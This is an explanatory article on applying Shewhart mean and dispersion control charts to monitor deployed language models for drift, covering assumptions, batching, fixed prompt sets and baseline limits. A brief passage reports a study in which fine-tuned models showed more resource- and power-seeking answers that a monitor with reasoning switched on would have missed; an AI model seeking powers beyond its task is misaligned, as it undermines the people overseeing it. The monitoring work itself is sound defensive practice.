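# Shewhart x-bar and s charts for detecting drift in deployed language models, and where their assumptions fail

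## What the two charts show and what they assume

A control chart is a plot of repeated measurements over time, with lines that separate ordinary variation from variation worth investigating. Walter Shewhart devised it at Bell Labs in the 1920s, when the company's engineers wanted fewer failures in underground telephone equipment. Factories and hospitals still use it. An x-bar and s chart is a pair of control charts for measurements that come in groups. The x-bar chart tracks the average of each group, and the s chart tracks the spread within it. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) lists an x-bar chart with a companion chart for spread as the most common choice for such data.

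The same two charts can monitor a deployed language model. Each measurement is then a score, the number given to one output, which may be a rating from a second language model acting as judge, a pass or fail, or the output's length. A batch is the group of scores used to compute one plotted point (quality engineers call it a subgroup or sample), and n is the number of scores in it. Drift means any lasting change in the distribution of scores, sudden or gradual, whatever its cause.

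Suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant, and every day a judge rates 25 of its replies from 0 to 100. Over a stable period the scores average 72 with a standard deviation of 10. An average of 25 independent scores varies much less than a single score does. Its standard deviation, known as the standard error, is σ/√n, or 10/5 = 2. The mean chart (the x-bar chart) has a centre line at 72 and control limits three standard errors either side:

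μ ± 3σ/√n = 72 ± 6

Each day's average becomes a point on the chart. An average of 69 is three points worse than usual but requires no action, while an average of 65 is an alarm, and someone should look for a cause.

The s chart plots the standard deviation of each batch. For batches of 25 normal scores with a standard deviation of 10, its centre line is near 9.9 and its limits are near 5.6 and 14.2. It can detect changes that don't affect the average. If an update makes half the replies 15 points better and the other half 15 points worse, the average stays at 72, but the standard deviation rises from 10 to about 18. A dashboard of daily averages would miss the decline in answers for half the customers.

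The control limits rest on Shewhart's distinction between two sources of variation. Common causes are the many small influences always at work in a stable process. An assignable cause is a specific disturbance that an investigator could find and perhaps remove. Language models have plenty of common-cause variation, even when the request never changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and recorded the log probabilities of the next token, the logarithms of the chances the model assigns to each possible continuation. The values fluctuated around a steady average, partly because a server processes each request alongside other people's and the request may run on different hardware. Most operators deliberately add more randomness by sampling the words of each reply.

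Bell's engineers had already learned that adjusting a process after every poor reading makes its output more variable. A team that rewrites its assistant's instructions after each bad day makes the same mistake of treating common-cause variation as if it had an assignable cause.

### What can change in a deployed system

The most obvious thing that can change is the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, further reinforcement learning, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and quantization (storing the model's weights at lower precision to save money). The serving layer can also change while the model stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues count new software versions and different graphics processors among the modifications that can alter outputs. The system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's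 text, can change too. In three incidents in 2025, users of Grok on the platform X received a model with an altered system prompt. Two of the incidents were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

Outsiders may not hear about such changes. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model described in compliance documents may then differ from the one people use.

Scores can also change when the model has not. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, adds several causes: shifting prompts, new user populations, adversarial use and changes in the documents that a system retrieves before it answers. A support assistant will score lower in the week after a confusing product launch because customers ask harder questions. The judge is usually a model accessed through a third party's API, and *Who Drifted* (2026) warns that an unannounced update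 to it can shift the scores even if the product is unchanged. An alarm on either chart is evidence that the distribution of scores has changed, but it does not identify the cause.

### Baseline, live monitoring and the average run length

Engineers use control charts in two stages. In the baseline, or Phase I, they collect a run of past batches, look for disturbances, remove batches whose assignable causes they have identified, and calculate the limits from the rest. In live monitoring, or Phase II, they hold those limits fixed and plot each new batch as it arrives. Zwetsloot and colleagues think researchers neglect the baseline, where most of the learning about a process happens. They also add a preparatory phase to choose and check the measurement, and a maintenance phase to check whether the old baseline still fits.

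The usual measure for live monitoring is the average run length, which is the expected number of batches until an alarm. If the batch averages are normal and independent, and the engineers know the true mean and standard deviation, each batch average has a 0.0027 probability of falling outside the mean chart's limits when nothing has changed. The expected wait for such a false alarm is 1/0.0027, or about 370 batches, which is roughly a year at one batch a day.

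The wait for a first false alarm varies widely around that average. Half of all first false alarms arrive within about 256 batches, and the chance of at least one in the first 30 is about 8%. The s chart produces false alarms too, and with batches of 25 normal scores, the two charts together produce one about every 180 batches. In practice nobody knows the true mean and standard deviation, and Zwetsloot and colleagues note that coming close to the textbook performance generally takes an impractically large baseline.

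The average run length also measures how quickly the chart detects a real change, and here a shorter one is better. If the assistant's true average drops by six points, the new average sits exactly on the lower limit. Half of all batch averages then fall below the limit, so the chart takes two batches on average to signal the drop.

Researchers commonly design charts for an average run length of 200 or 370 in a stable process, but neither number is necessarily right for a given application. Zwetsloot and colleagues would set the figure by weighing the consequences of false alarms against those of missed changes. They also observe that the average run length is most useful when an alarm stops the process. Unlike some factory lines, an assistant normally keeps answering customers while somebody investigates, so its owners also need to know what share of real changes the chart catches and how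 long it takes to catch them.

Monitoring still has to account for false alarms over time. In *Who Drifted*, an ordinary significance test re-run at every step with a fixed threshold raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed.

### Where the three-sigma limits come from

In 1931 Shewhart justified his limits with Chebyshev's inequality, not with the normal distribution used to calculate the textbook figure of 0.0027. For any distribution with a finite variance, the probability of a value at least k standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/k². With k = 3, the probability that a point from a stable process falls outside the limits is therefore at most 1/9, or about 11%.

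The interpretation based on the normal distribution came later. In 1939 Shewhart noted that the probability of a false alarm is 0.003 if the plotted values are uncorrelated and normally distributed, and Zwetsloot and colleagues write that the connection with normal theory "quickly took root". Under normality, a false alarm occurs on average once every 370 batches, whereas Chebyshev's worst case allows one every nine. Shewhart himself thought that only experience of how the limits worked could justify them, not a theorem. Quality engineers still dispute whether the charts need normal data.

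Chebyshev's inequality assumes that the standard deviation of the plotted value is known. The mean chart uses σ/√n, which is correct only when the scores within a batch are independent. If the 25 replies resemble one another, for example because they all concern the same outage, the true standard error is larger than 2. The lines at 66 and 78 are then fewer than three true standard errors from the centre, and neither the 11% guarantee nor the 0.27% one holds.

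### The assumptions

Even with the true mean and standard deviation in hand, the promise of one false alarm in 370 batches depends on four things.

1. The scores are normal. Pass-or-fail scores plainly are not, since they take two values. Judges' ratings can be nearly as lumpy: in a test of the judge Mistral-Small on a pool of research proposals, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found 93% of the scores on a single value. Averaging over a batch softens this problem for the mean chart, but much less for the dispersion chart.

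2. The scores are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Xie doubts that deployed systems behave this way, since users adapt to earlier replies and tools create feedback loops. Factories have the same trouble. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) rejected classical charts for a production line with autocorrelated data, because they would have stopped the line far more often than the factory's existing rules did.

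3. Every batch has the same size. If the assistant's owners can score only 9 replies on a Sunday, the correct limits for that day are 72 ± 10. Against the weekday limits of 72 ± 6, a quiet Sunday has a much higher chance of a false alarm.

4. The measurement stays the same. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) followed a language-model application through 38 evaluation runs. Its success rate seemed to show the application getting worse, but the question bank had grown from 59 to 133 scenarios and the new ones were harder. Judges are no steadier: all five version changes that *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined shifted how severely the judge scored.

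### Published applications to language models

Control charts are already routine for some other kinds of medical AI. *State of the AI*, an account of radiology tools that a medical centre built for itself, describes regular monitoring that includes control charts with limits for counts such as how often staff use each tool. But no published study appears to report results from running the mean and dispersion charts together on a deployed language model's quality scores.

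Xie makes a good argument for this general kind of monitoring, proposing that statisticians treat the deployment of language models as a problem of statistical process control. Each completed interaction yields a score, a detection statistic summarises the scores so far, and an alarm sounds the first time the statistic exceeds a threshold chosen to control false alarms. The mean chart is about the simplest case. Its statistic is the distance of the latest batch average from the centre line, in standard errors, and its threshold is three. But Xie prefers methods that accumulate evidence over time and allow for dependence, and the article contains no data, so it leaves open whether a Shewhart chart is the right way to monitor deployed models.

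The largest body of live data comes from Chauvin and colleagues, who queried 189 model endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. For each endpoint they compared the log probabilities in adjacent windows of 24 readings, and raised an alarm when the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Shewhart's limit is three standard deviations, but hourly checks on 189 endpoints come to 4,536 tests a day, and about six of those would exceed a three-sigma upper limit by chance even if the data were perfectly normal. Successive windows also share most of their readings, so the tests are far from independent. The method flagged 37 suspected changes, none of which a provider confirmed. Of the providers the researchers contacted, two did not reply and two declined to share details. The study is therefore good evidence that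 limits of this kind can run cheaply at scale, but weak evidence about how often the alarms are correct. A change in log probabilities also doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse.

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tracked quality scores over time by running about a hundred fixed pass-or-fail tests on 16 models on a regular schedule, daily for most of them. It plotted the results for 17 to 31 August 2026 without control limits, and took the day-to-day swings as a sign that models may both improve and degrade after release. The swings do not support that conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 traded places during the fortnight, but their averages were 73% and 72%, a difference of one test in a hundred, and two models that never changed would trade places as well. The two DeepSeek models swung the most, but they took only the 35 or so text tests, and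 an average over that many tests varies about 1.7 times as much as an average over a hundred at the same pass rate. In an earlier trial in July, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days, and on 29 July OpenAI reported that it had changed the model. That looks like an assignable cause, and control limits are the tool for telling such a drop from noise like that in August.

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) applied Shewhart's limits to one summary statistic from a simulation, but used no dispersion chart. Five agents built on a language model questioned one another and stored what they learned. The chart kept raising alarms as the agents' knowledge evolved when its limits were fixed from an early stretch of the simulation, but raised few when they were recalculated from the latest 200 steps. The system really had changed, in a way its owners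 would welcome, and the old baseline no longer described it, so it is not quite fair to call the first set of alarms false, as Helm and colleagues do.

Medical papers have proposed process control for language models but have not tested it. In *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models*, Harada (2026) borrowed the idea of control materials from clinical laboratories and gave ChatGPT 5.4 a panel of 190 forced choices. All 64 repeated comparisons came out the same way. But the whole baseline comes from one session on one day, so it contains no day-to-day variation from which to set control limits, and Harada states that the study does not demonstrate drift detection. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends process control methods for the scores of medical LLM judges, along with an alert whenever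 results on fixed test cases move more than 5% from baseline. This fixed tolerance ignores batch size. If 5% means five percentage points, and each of 100 cases passes independently with a probability of 90%, the alert would be false about once in 16 runs.

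## Choosing the score and forming the batches

Anyone setting up the two charts has to decide what to measure and which scores belong in the same batch before calculating any limits. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later because the formulas produce plausible limits from almost any numbers. Zwetsloot and colleagues call the choice of measurement primarily an engineering decision, citing Shewhart's colleague Harold Dodge, who described statistical quality control as 90% engineering and 10% statistics.

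### What to measure

A judge's rating usually carries the most information per reply. Suppose the owners of the customer-service assistant stopped using 0-to-100 ratings and marked each reply pass or fail, with a pass mark of 60. About 88% of replies would pass at the usual average rating of 72, and about 76% would pass if the true average fell by five points. In a batch of 25, that change is a drop of 2.5 standard errors in the average rating but 2.0 in the pass rate. The owners would need about 40 replies to make the pass rate as sensitive as 25 ratings. The rating loses this advantage if the judge gives nearly every reply the same score, as Mistral-Small did with research proposals.

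Pass-or-fail checks are easier to interpret, and some need no judge. For example, a program can test whether a reply quotes a valid order number. The pass rate p fixes the standard deviation of a single result at √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.3 at 90%. The s chart therefore adds no information to the x-bar chart, and quality engineers normally plot proportions on a single chart, the p-chart.

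*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows how small a change such checks can detect. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and put the same questions to every version. One set of 30 questions, each worded six ways, tested whether the model would seek resources or powers that its task did not need. When a model answered correctly about 95% of the time, the set could detect a fall of about three percentage points in four out of five comparisons. When a model answered correctly 63% or 85% of the time, the fall had to be between 6.5 and 11 points to be detected as often.

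A refusal rate is a pass-or-fail score for one behaviour. It can reveal changes that an average quality rating may miss, such as a model becoming more willing to help with dangerous requests or a new filter turning away ordinary customers. But it is noisy. With 35 harmful requests, Kaplan could detect only changes of 11 to 23 points, and a fall in refusals from 87% to 79% after fine-tuning on entirely correct advice was within the noise. Refusals are also rare in live traffic. If the assistant refuses 1% of requests, 78% of batches of 25 will contain none. *The Forgotten Art of Rational Subgrouping*, a textbook chapter that draws mainly on healthcare, recommends at least five events in each batch, which here would mean 500 replies.

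Output length is very easy to record and needs no judge. It is useful for noticing that something has changed, but not for telling whether the change matters. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction the company added to its coding assistant on 16 April 2026, which told it to keep final responses under 100 words unless the task needed more. A length chart would probably have raised an alarm at once, and the engineers would have dismissed it because they wanted shorter replies. The instruction also made the assistant worse at coding. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline, and the company found a 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations.

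Asking more questions often reduces noise more than using a better judge. When Kaplan had the same model label 600 replies twice, 98.5% of the labels agreed, and the labelling accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in comparisons. Most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models, which more questions would average out. These were simple labels, so a judge rating on a 100-point scale may well add more noise. A consistent judge can also change later, so *Who Drifted* has the current judge re-score an anchor set of human-labelled stored outputs.

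Combining several scores into one overall figure can hide shifts in individual scores. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found clear shifts in two of them while the overall score did not move. Charting each score separately avoids this but produces more false alarms. Three independent pairs of charts would together produce one about every 60 batches, compared with every 180 for a single pair.

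### Rational subgrouping

The x-bar chart's limits are calculated from the average spread within batches, so anything that increases that spread widens the limits and makes changes harder to detect. Rational subgrouping means forming batches so that an assignable cause shows up as a difference between batches and does not increase the spread within them.

In *What Is a Rational Subgroup?*, the statistician Donald Wheeler sets two conditions for a batch. Its scores must come from essentially the same conditions, and the variation among them must be a fair measure of the routine variation from one batch to the next. His example is an asthma patient who measures the force of her breath four times a day, before and after medication, morning and evening. If each day is a batch, the medication's effect adds to the variation within every batch, so the limits become far too wide and the daily averages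 stay close to the centre line. If each batch instead holds five days of readings from the same time of day, the chart signals constantly, but the signals reflect only the effect of the medication.

### Batches by time, version, server and task

The easiest way to form batches is by time. Suppose a faulty deployment lowers every reply's score by ten points for two hours. If the assistant's owners spread their 25 daily ratings evenly around the clock, about two fall in the bad period and the daily average drops by 0.8 points, far inside limits of ±6. If they instead used hourly batches of 25 ratings, each of the two bad hours would have a 98% chance of triggering an alarm. However, they would have to score 600 replies a day, and the mean chart would give a false alarm about every 15 days instead of once a year. *The Forgotten Art of Rational Subgrouping* advises collecting data at least as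 finely as the changes one hopes to detect, since an analyst can merge fine data later but cannot split coarse data. Batches can also be too narrow. If customers normally ask harder questions at 3 a.m. than at noon, limits based on the spread within each hour will be too tight because they leave out the normal variation between hours.

During a gradual release, each model version needs its own batches. If a fifth of requests go to a new version that scores 15 points worse, the average of a mixed batch falls to 69 and its standard deviation rises to about 11.7. Both are inside their limits, so the mean chart raises an alarm on only about one day in ten. A batch of 25 replies from the new version alone would average 57 and almost certainly raise an alarm on the first day.

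Anthropic traced a month of complaints about Claude Code to three changes. Each affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Rational subgrouping by model and setting would have helped with part of this, because the company knew which models and settings it had changed. But one change introduced a bug that appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and nobody is likely to have made a separate batch for such sessions in advance.

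Servers are another source of differences. The developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, each requiring its own optimisations. A fault on one affects only the requests sent there, so Anthropic's engineers would benefit from batching by platform. Outside customers usually cannot see which machine answered. Kaplan found that, even without a fault, readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about three points between server instances.

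Task type is probably the most common thing to mix by accident. Suppose half the assistant's customers ask about billing, where replies average 80, and half ask technical questions, where they average 64. The standard deviation within each type is 6, so the overall mean is 72 and the overall standard deviation is √(8² + 6²) = 10, as before. If the technical replies then score six points lower, the overall mean drops to 69 and the standard deviation rises to about 12.5. Both are within limits, and the mean chart raises an alarm on only 12% of days. A separate chart for technical replies, with only 12 replies a day, has limits of 64 ± 5.2 and raises an alarm on 68% of days.

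Fixing the proportions, so that every batch contains 13 billing replies and 12 technical ones, is the worst option if the limits still come from the usual formula. *Lecture # 23* (Sutherland, 2005) describes the same mistake with four machines that each contribute one part to every batch. Each machine's output has a standard deviation of 1, but the spread within batches gives an estimate of about 3 because it includes the differences between machines. For the assistant, fixed proportions reduce the standard error of the batch average from 2 to 1.2, since the mix of tasks no longer varies by chance. The usual formula doesn't account for this reduction, so the limits stay near ±6, or five true standard errors. Calculating them from the spread within each task type gives ±3.6.

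The table shows the chance of an alarm on a given day for each way of using the same 25 ratings.

| Grouping | Technical replies fall 6 points | All replies fall 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Random mix, one mean chart | 12% | 7% |
| Fixed proportions, usual limits | under 1% | under 1% |
| Fixed proportions, limits from the spread within each type | 27% | 31% |
| Two separate mean charts | 68% | 21% |

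Splitting by task works much better for a fault confined to one task and somewhat worse for a fault that affects every task. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes that hospitals pool their monitoring of all tasks that draw on the same ability, such as summarising, because a rare fault may be too infrequent to notice in any single task. In its hypothetical example, omissions in three kinds of medical summary become significant only when combined. The arithmetic is sound, and a team can keep a combined chart with corrected limits alongside the separate ones.

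### Live traffic or a fixed prompt set

A monitor can score a sample of real replies, or it can send the same test prompts to the system for every batch. Real replies reflect what users receive, but users and their questions change. If technical questions rise from half of the assistant's traffic to 80% after a product launch, the average score drops from 72 to 67.2 even though no kind of reply has got worse, and the mixed mean chart raises an alarm on about a quarter of days.

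Small changes in who is asking can also change the outputs. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) asked a Gemini model 50 times to name the best album ever. At the lowest of three randomness settings, it chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90% of the time. When the prompt gave the user's age, the most common answer switched to *Abbey Road* between ages 60 and 70. An unchanged model would therefore produce different outputs as its customer base aged. Garcia-Lorite and Merino use repeated runs of fixed prompts as the reference for later comparisons, with production logs as a complement.

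A fixed prompt set removes this source of variation, so an alarm points to a change in the system or the judge. But it can detect only changes that affect its own prompts, and it becomes less representative as customers turn to new products and ask new questions. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers that year, and Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had not captured the degradation users were reporting. No set of prompts sent in fresh sessions would have detected the bug in idle sessions the following spring.

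The prompts must also run with the settings that users get. One of Kaplan's models, fine-tuned on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, looked unchanged when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy on the self-interest questions was 30 points lower than that of a version trained on correct advice. If the operator had switched reasoning off for customers to save money but left it on in the monitor, the monitor would have missed this difference.

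For most deployments, it is sensible to run both, on separate charts. But the fixed set needs different limits, and those from the standard formula are badly wrong for it.

### How a fixed prompt set hides a fall

Suppose the prompt set has 25 prompts and the judge scores each answer from 0 to 1. Some prompts are harder than others, so their long-run average scores differ, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Rerunning any one prompt gives slightly different scores, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard deviation of a batch combines the two:

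s ≈ √(0.20² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.206

The usual formula then puts the mean chart's limits at

± 3 × 0.206/√25 ≈ ± 0.124

These limits would be right if every batch contained 25 new prompts drawn at random, because a batch might then happen to contain more hard ones. But the prompts are the same every time. Their differences in difficulty are identical in every batch and cannot move the average. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the general point by splitting the variance of a score into variance between questions and variance between reruns of one question. On a fixed set, only the rerun variance affects the average. The true standard error is therefore

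0.05/√25 = 0.010

The limits are more than 12 true standard errors from the centre. An update that lowers the average score by 0.05 causes a fall of five standard errors, which is too large to mistake for noise, but it moves the average only 40% of the way to the lower limit. The x-bar chart would then take around ten trillion batches, on average, to raise an alarm. The s chart is also insensitive, because rerun noise would have to more than quadruple before s crossed its upper limit of about 0.296.

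This chart has the same flaw as Wheeler's asthma chart, with prompts in place of medication times, and its points also cluster too closely around the centre line. On a chart with correct limits, about a third of points lie more than one standard error from the centre, outside the middle third of the band. The chance of 30 batches in a row all falling within the middle third of such a chart is about one in 100,000. Readers can easily mistake this clustering for evidence that the model is stable.

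The limits are too wide by a factor of √(1 + (spread between prompts/rerun noise)²), which is 4.1 in this example. The problem is often milder with pass-or-fail scores. If 20 of the 25 prompts always pass and the other five pass half the time, the limits are only about a third too wide. A system that answers almost identically every time has hardly any rerun noise, so its limits are far too wide and its chart will miss nearly all drift.

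### Charting differences from each prompt's own average

When batches are badly formed, Wheeler advises regrouping the data and leaving the computations alone. Here that would mean charting each prompt separately, with several reruns of that prompt as the batch. But 25 mean charts would together produce a false alarm about every 15 batches, and each would be poor at detecting a small drop shared by all the prompts.

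Factories that switch frequently between products have a better solution. SAS's *Short Run Process Control* calls it the difference from nominal approach: subtract each product's own central value from its measurements, then chart the differences. For a prompt set, run every prompt repeatedly during the baseline and record its mean score. In live monitoring, plot

difference = score − that prompt's baseline mean

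The differences in difficulty cancel. The standard deviation within a batch is now about 0.05, and the mean chart's limits are

0 ± 3 × 0.05/√25 = ± 0.03

The fall of 0.05 now lies well outside the limits, and the first batch after the update has a 98% chance of raising an alarm. The s chart also becomes useful again, because its centre line is near 0.05 and a doubling of rerun noise would be easy to see. With live traffic, the owners would need 425 replies per batch to get equally narrow limits. Wang reports a similar gain when comparing two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When the two sets of results were treated as unrelated, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable. Comparing the models problem by problem, with each model's results averaged over repeated runs, reduced this to between two and four points.

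The baseline means must be reasonably accurate, because an error in them shifts every later point by the same amount. Twenty-five baseline runs are plenty here, since they leave a typical offset of 0.002, a fifth of a standard error. Two or three runs would leave an offset of more than half a standard error.

SAS adds that the method assumes equal variability across products, and recommends dividing by each product's own standard deviation when that assumption fails. In a factory, a batch usually contains a single product, so a more variable product would have limits that are too narrow. Dividing is less necessary for a prompt set because every batch contains every prompt, so the average spread gives the right limits for the mean chart even if some prompts are noisier. It can also do harm, because a prompt that almost always gets the same score has a standard deviation near zero, and a trivial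 change in its score would then dominate the batch.

The repair also makes it easier to keep the prompts up to date, because adding harder questions no longer looks like a decline. A new prompt can replace an old one as soon as it has its own baseline mean, provided the system has not drifted in the meantime. If it has, the new prompt's baseline will include the drift, so replacing only a few prompts at a time is safer.

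The ±0.03 limits assume that rerun noise is independent from prompt to prompt. A server that lowers every score slightly on some days violates that assumption. The three-point differences that Kaplan saw between server instances equal 0.03 on this scale, enough to put the batch average on the limit and cause a false alarm about half the time. If the baseline batch averages vary by much more than 0.010 from run to run, the prompts share some source of noise, and the limits must allow for it.

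## Calculating the control limits from a baseline

Once a team has chosen its score and formed its batches, it can calculate the limits with simple arithmetic. Suppose the company with the customer-service assistant also runs a tool that summarises documents, and each day a judge rates 25 randomly chosen summaries from 0 to 1. The team uses 30 days of ratings as a baseline and calculates the limits in four steps.

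1. Calculate the mean of each batch.
2. Calculate the standard deviation s of each batch about that batch's own mean, dividing the sum of squares by n − 1.
3. Average the 30 means to get the grand mean, and average the 30 standard deviations to get the average s.
4. Put the mean chart's limits at the grand mean ± A3 × average s, and the dispersion chart's limits at B3 × average s and B4 × average s. The constants A3, B3 and B4 depend only on n.

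Suppose the grand mean is 0.82 and the average s is 0.12. For batches of 25 the constants are 0.606, 0.565 and 1.435, so the limits are

mean chart: 0.82 ± 0.606 × 0.12 = 0.747 and 0.893

dispersion chart: 0.565 × 0.12 = 0.068 and 1.435 × 0.12 = 0.172

A day with a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.15 would need no action. A mean of 0.74 would raise an alarm on the x-bar chart. A standard deviation of 0.18 would raise one on the s chart, even if that day's mean was 0.82.

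### Where the constants come from

The constants are needed because s is, on average, slightly smaller than the true standard deviation σ. The sample variance s² has no such bias, but an average of square roots is smaller than the square root of an average. If two batches have standard deviations of 5 and 15, their variances average 125, which has a square root of 11.2, while the standard deviations themselves average only 10. For normal scores the shortfall depends only on n:

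E[s] = c4 σ, where c4 = √(2/(n − 1)) × Γ(n/2) / Γ((n − 1)/2)

Here E[s] is the long-run average of s, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula holds because (n − 1)s²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For n = 25, c4 is 0.9896, so an s chart for scores with a standard deviation of 10 has its centre line near 9.9.

The standard deviation of s itself takes one more step. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, and the average of s² is σ². Therefore

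SD(s) = √(σ² − c4²σ²) = σ√(1 − c4²)

The mean chart's limits are three standard errors, 3σ/√n, either side of the centre. The team doesn't know σ, but the average s divided by c4 estimates it, which gives

A3 = 3 / (c4 √n)

The dispersion chart's limits are three standard deviations of s either side of the average s. Replacing σ in the same way and taking out the average s as a common factor gives

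B3 = 1 − 3√(1 − c4²)/c4 and B4 = 1 + 3√(1 − c4²)/c4

University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* lists the values for batches of 2 to 25, including these:

| n | c4 | A3 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9400 | 1.427 | 0 | 2.089 |
| 10 | 0.9727 | 0.975 | 0.284 | 1.716 |
| 25 | 0.9896 | 0.606 | 0.565 | 1.435 |

For n = 5 the formula for B3 gives −0.089. A standard deviation cannot be negative, so the convention is to use zero. A dispersion chart with batches of five or fewer therefore cannot signal a fall in spread. For batches larger than 25, York gives the approximation 1 ∓ 3/√(2n) for B3 and B4. At n = 100 this puts the dispersion limits 21.2% either side of the centre line, compared with an exact figure of 21.3%. When n is larger than 25, c4 is also above 0.99, so A3 differs from 3/√n by about 1% or less. All these values assume normal scores.

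### Two ways to get the spread wrong

Step 2 is easy to get wrong in code because the standard deviation function in NumPy, a widely used Python library, divides by n instead of n − 1 unless the user changes a setting. The dispersion chart still works because its points and limits shrink together, but the mean chart's limits become too narrow. False alarms then occur about every 304 batches instead of every 370 with batches of 25, and about every 137 with batches of five.

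A more serious mistake is to ignore the spread within batches and set the limits at three times the standard deviation of the 30 daily means. Suppose an unnoticed update halfway through the baseline lowered the true mean from 0.87 to 0.77. The daily means would then have a standard deviation of about 0.056, the limits would be 0.17 from the centre, and all 30 days would look normal. Limits calculated from the spread within batches would stay at about ±0.073, and around five of the 30 days would fall outside them. The wider limits are appropriate only if days routinely differ for reasons nobody can remove, which the team would have to establish first.

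### Standard deviation or range

Many older charts measure the spread of a batch by its range, the highest score minus the lowest. Mahmoud (2010), in *Estimating the standard deviation in quality control applications*, attributes this to the range being simple to compute, although s was known to be more efficient. The range uses only two scores, so it wastes more information as batches grow. York's factors imply that an estimate of σ from ranges is about 95% as efficient as one from standard deviations when n is 5, 85% when n is 10, and 65% when n is 25. With 25 summaries per batch, the ranges of 30 batches would therefore estimate σ about as precisely as the standard deviations of 20 batches.

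The range's ease of calculation no longer matters now that computers do the arithmetic, but some software still uses the range by default. The procedure described in SAS's *XCHART Statement* estimates σ from ranges unless the user selects the STDDEVIATIONS option.

### Average s or pooled standard deviation

There are also two ways to combine the standard deviations of the baseline batches. One is the average s. The other is the pooled standard deviation, which averages the variances and then takes the square root. For m batches of equal size it is

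pooled s = √((s₁² + s₂² + … + sₘ²)/m)

If the true spread never changes, the pooled version is slightly more precise. The average s needs about 5% more batches to match it when n is 5, and about 1% more when n is 25.

But pooling squares the standard deviations, which gives extra weight to unusually large ones. Suppose 29 batches have a standard deviation of 0.12 and one has 0.30. The average s rises by 5%, to 0.126, and the pooled standard deviation rises by 8%, to 0.130. SAS warns of this inflation and notes that process control does not generally assume a constant σ. Schoonhoven and Does (2013), in *A robust Xbar control chart*, describe the pooled standard deviation as slightly more efficient but the most sensitive to contamination.

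The average s is therefore a sensible choice while the baseline may still contain disturbances. Once these are removed, the pooled standard deviation is better for small batches or batches of different sizes, since it can weight each batch by its degrees of freedom. With equal batches of 25, the choice hardly matters.

A team that switches to the pooled standard deviation also needs different constants. Pooling removes nearly all the bias because the correction depends on the whole baseline. The correction factor is c4 evaluated at m(n − 1) + 1 instead of n, which is 0.9997 for 30 batches of 25. The mean chart's limits are therefore three times the pooled s over √n on either side of the center line. Dividing the pooled s by the ordinary c4 would make these limits 6% too wide with batches of five. For the s chart, York's table has separate factors, B5 and B6, which multiply an estimate of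 σ instead of the average s.

### Cleaning the baseline

The first set of limits is provisional, because the baseline may include days when something was wrong. The team plots the baseline batches against these limits and investigates every point outside them. The usual rule, given in an Auburn University text on control charts, is to remove a point if the team finds an assignable cause and otherwise keep it as a false alarm.

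Suppose the summariser's team had collected 32 days of data. On two of them the store of source documents was offline, and the batches had means of 0.66 and 0.70 and standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.20. With those days included, the grand mean was 0.811 and the average s was 0.126, so the provisional limits were 0.735 and 0.887 for the mean and 0.071 and 0.180 for the standard deviation. Both days fell outside the limits on both charts. The team found the outage in its server logs, removed the two days and recalculated, which gave the earlier limits of 0.747 and 0.893 for the mean.

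Points that were inside the first limits can fall outside the recalculated ones. A third day, with a mean of 0.742, was inside the provisional limits but is outside the new ones. If the team investigates and finds nothing unusual, that day stays in the baseline. Such points occur even when the process is stable, and about 15% of stable 30-day baselines will have at least one point outside the limits of either chart.

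Deleting every outlying day from the baseline makes the system look more stable than it is. If one day in 20 is noisy for reasons nobody has identified, noisy days are part of the process and will keep occurring during live monitoring. Limits calculated without them will raise an alarm each time.

Schoonhoven and Does instead make deletion part of the calculation. They first measure each batch by its interquartile range, the spread of roughly the middle half of its scores, which a few extreme values barely affect. They discard batches whose interquartile range is implausibly large or small, then individual scores that lie too far from the middle of their batch, and calculate the average s from the remaining scores. In simulations with batches of five and nine, this method performed substantially better than standard ones when the baseline contained disturbances, and almost as well when it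 did not.

Those simulations added artificial disturbances to normal data, so any extreme value was likely to be one of the disturbances. For the summariser, however, the second round of deletions would remove any of the judge's ratings more than about 0.36 from the middle of its batch, and a summary that scores 0.30 may be the kind of failure the company wants to monitor. The robust limits are still useful for finding suspicious days, because one very bad day cannot inflate them enough to hide another. The decision to delete should depend on what the investigation finds.
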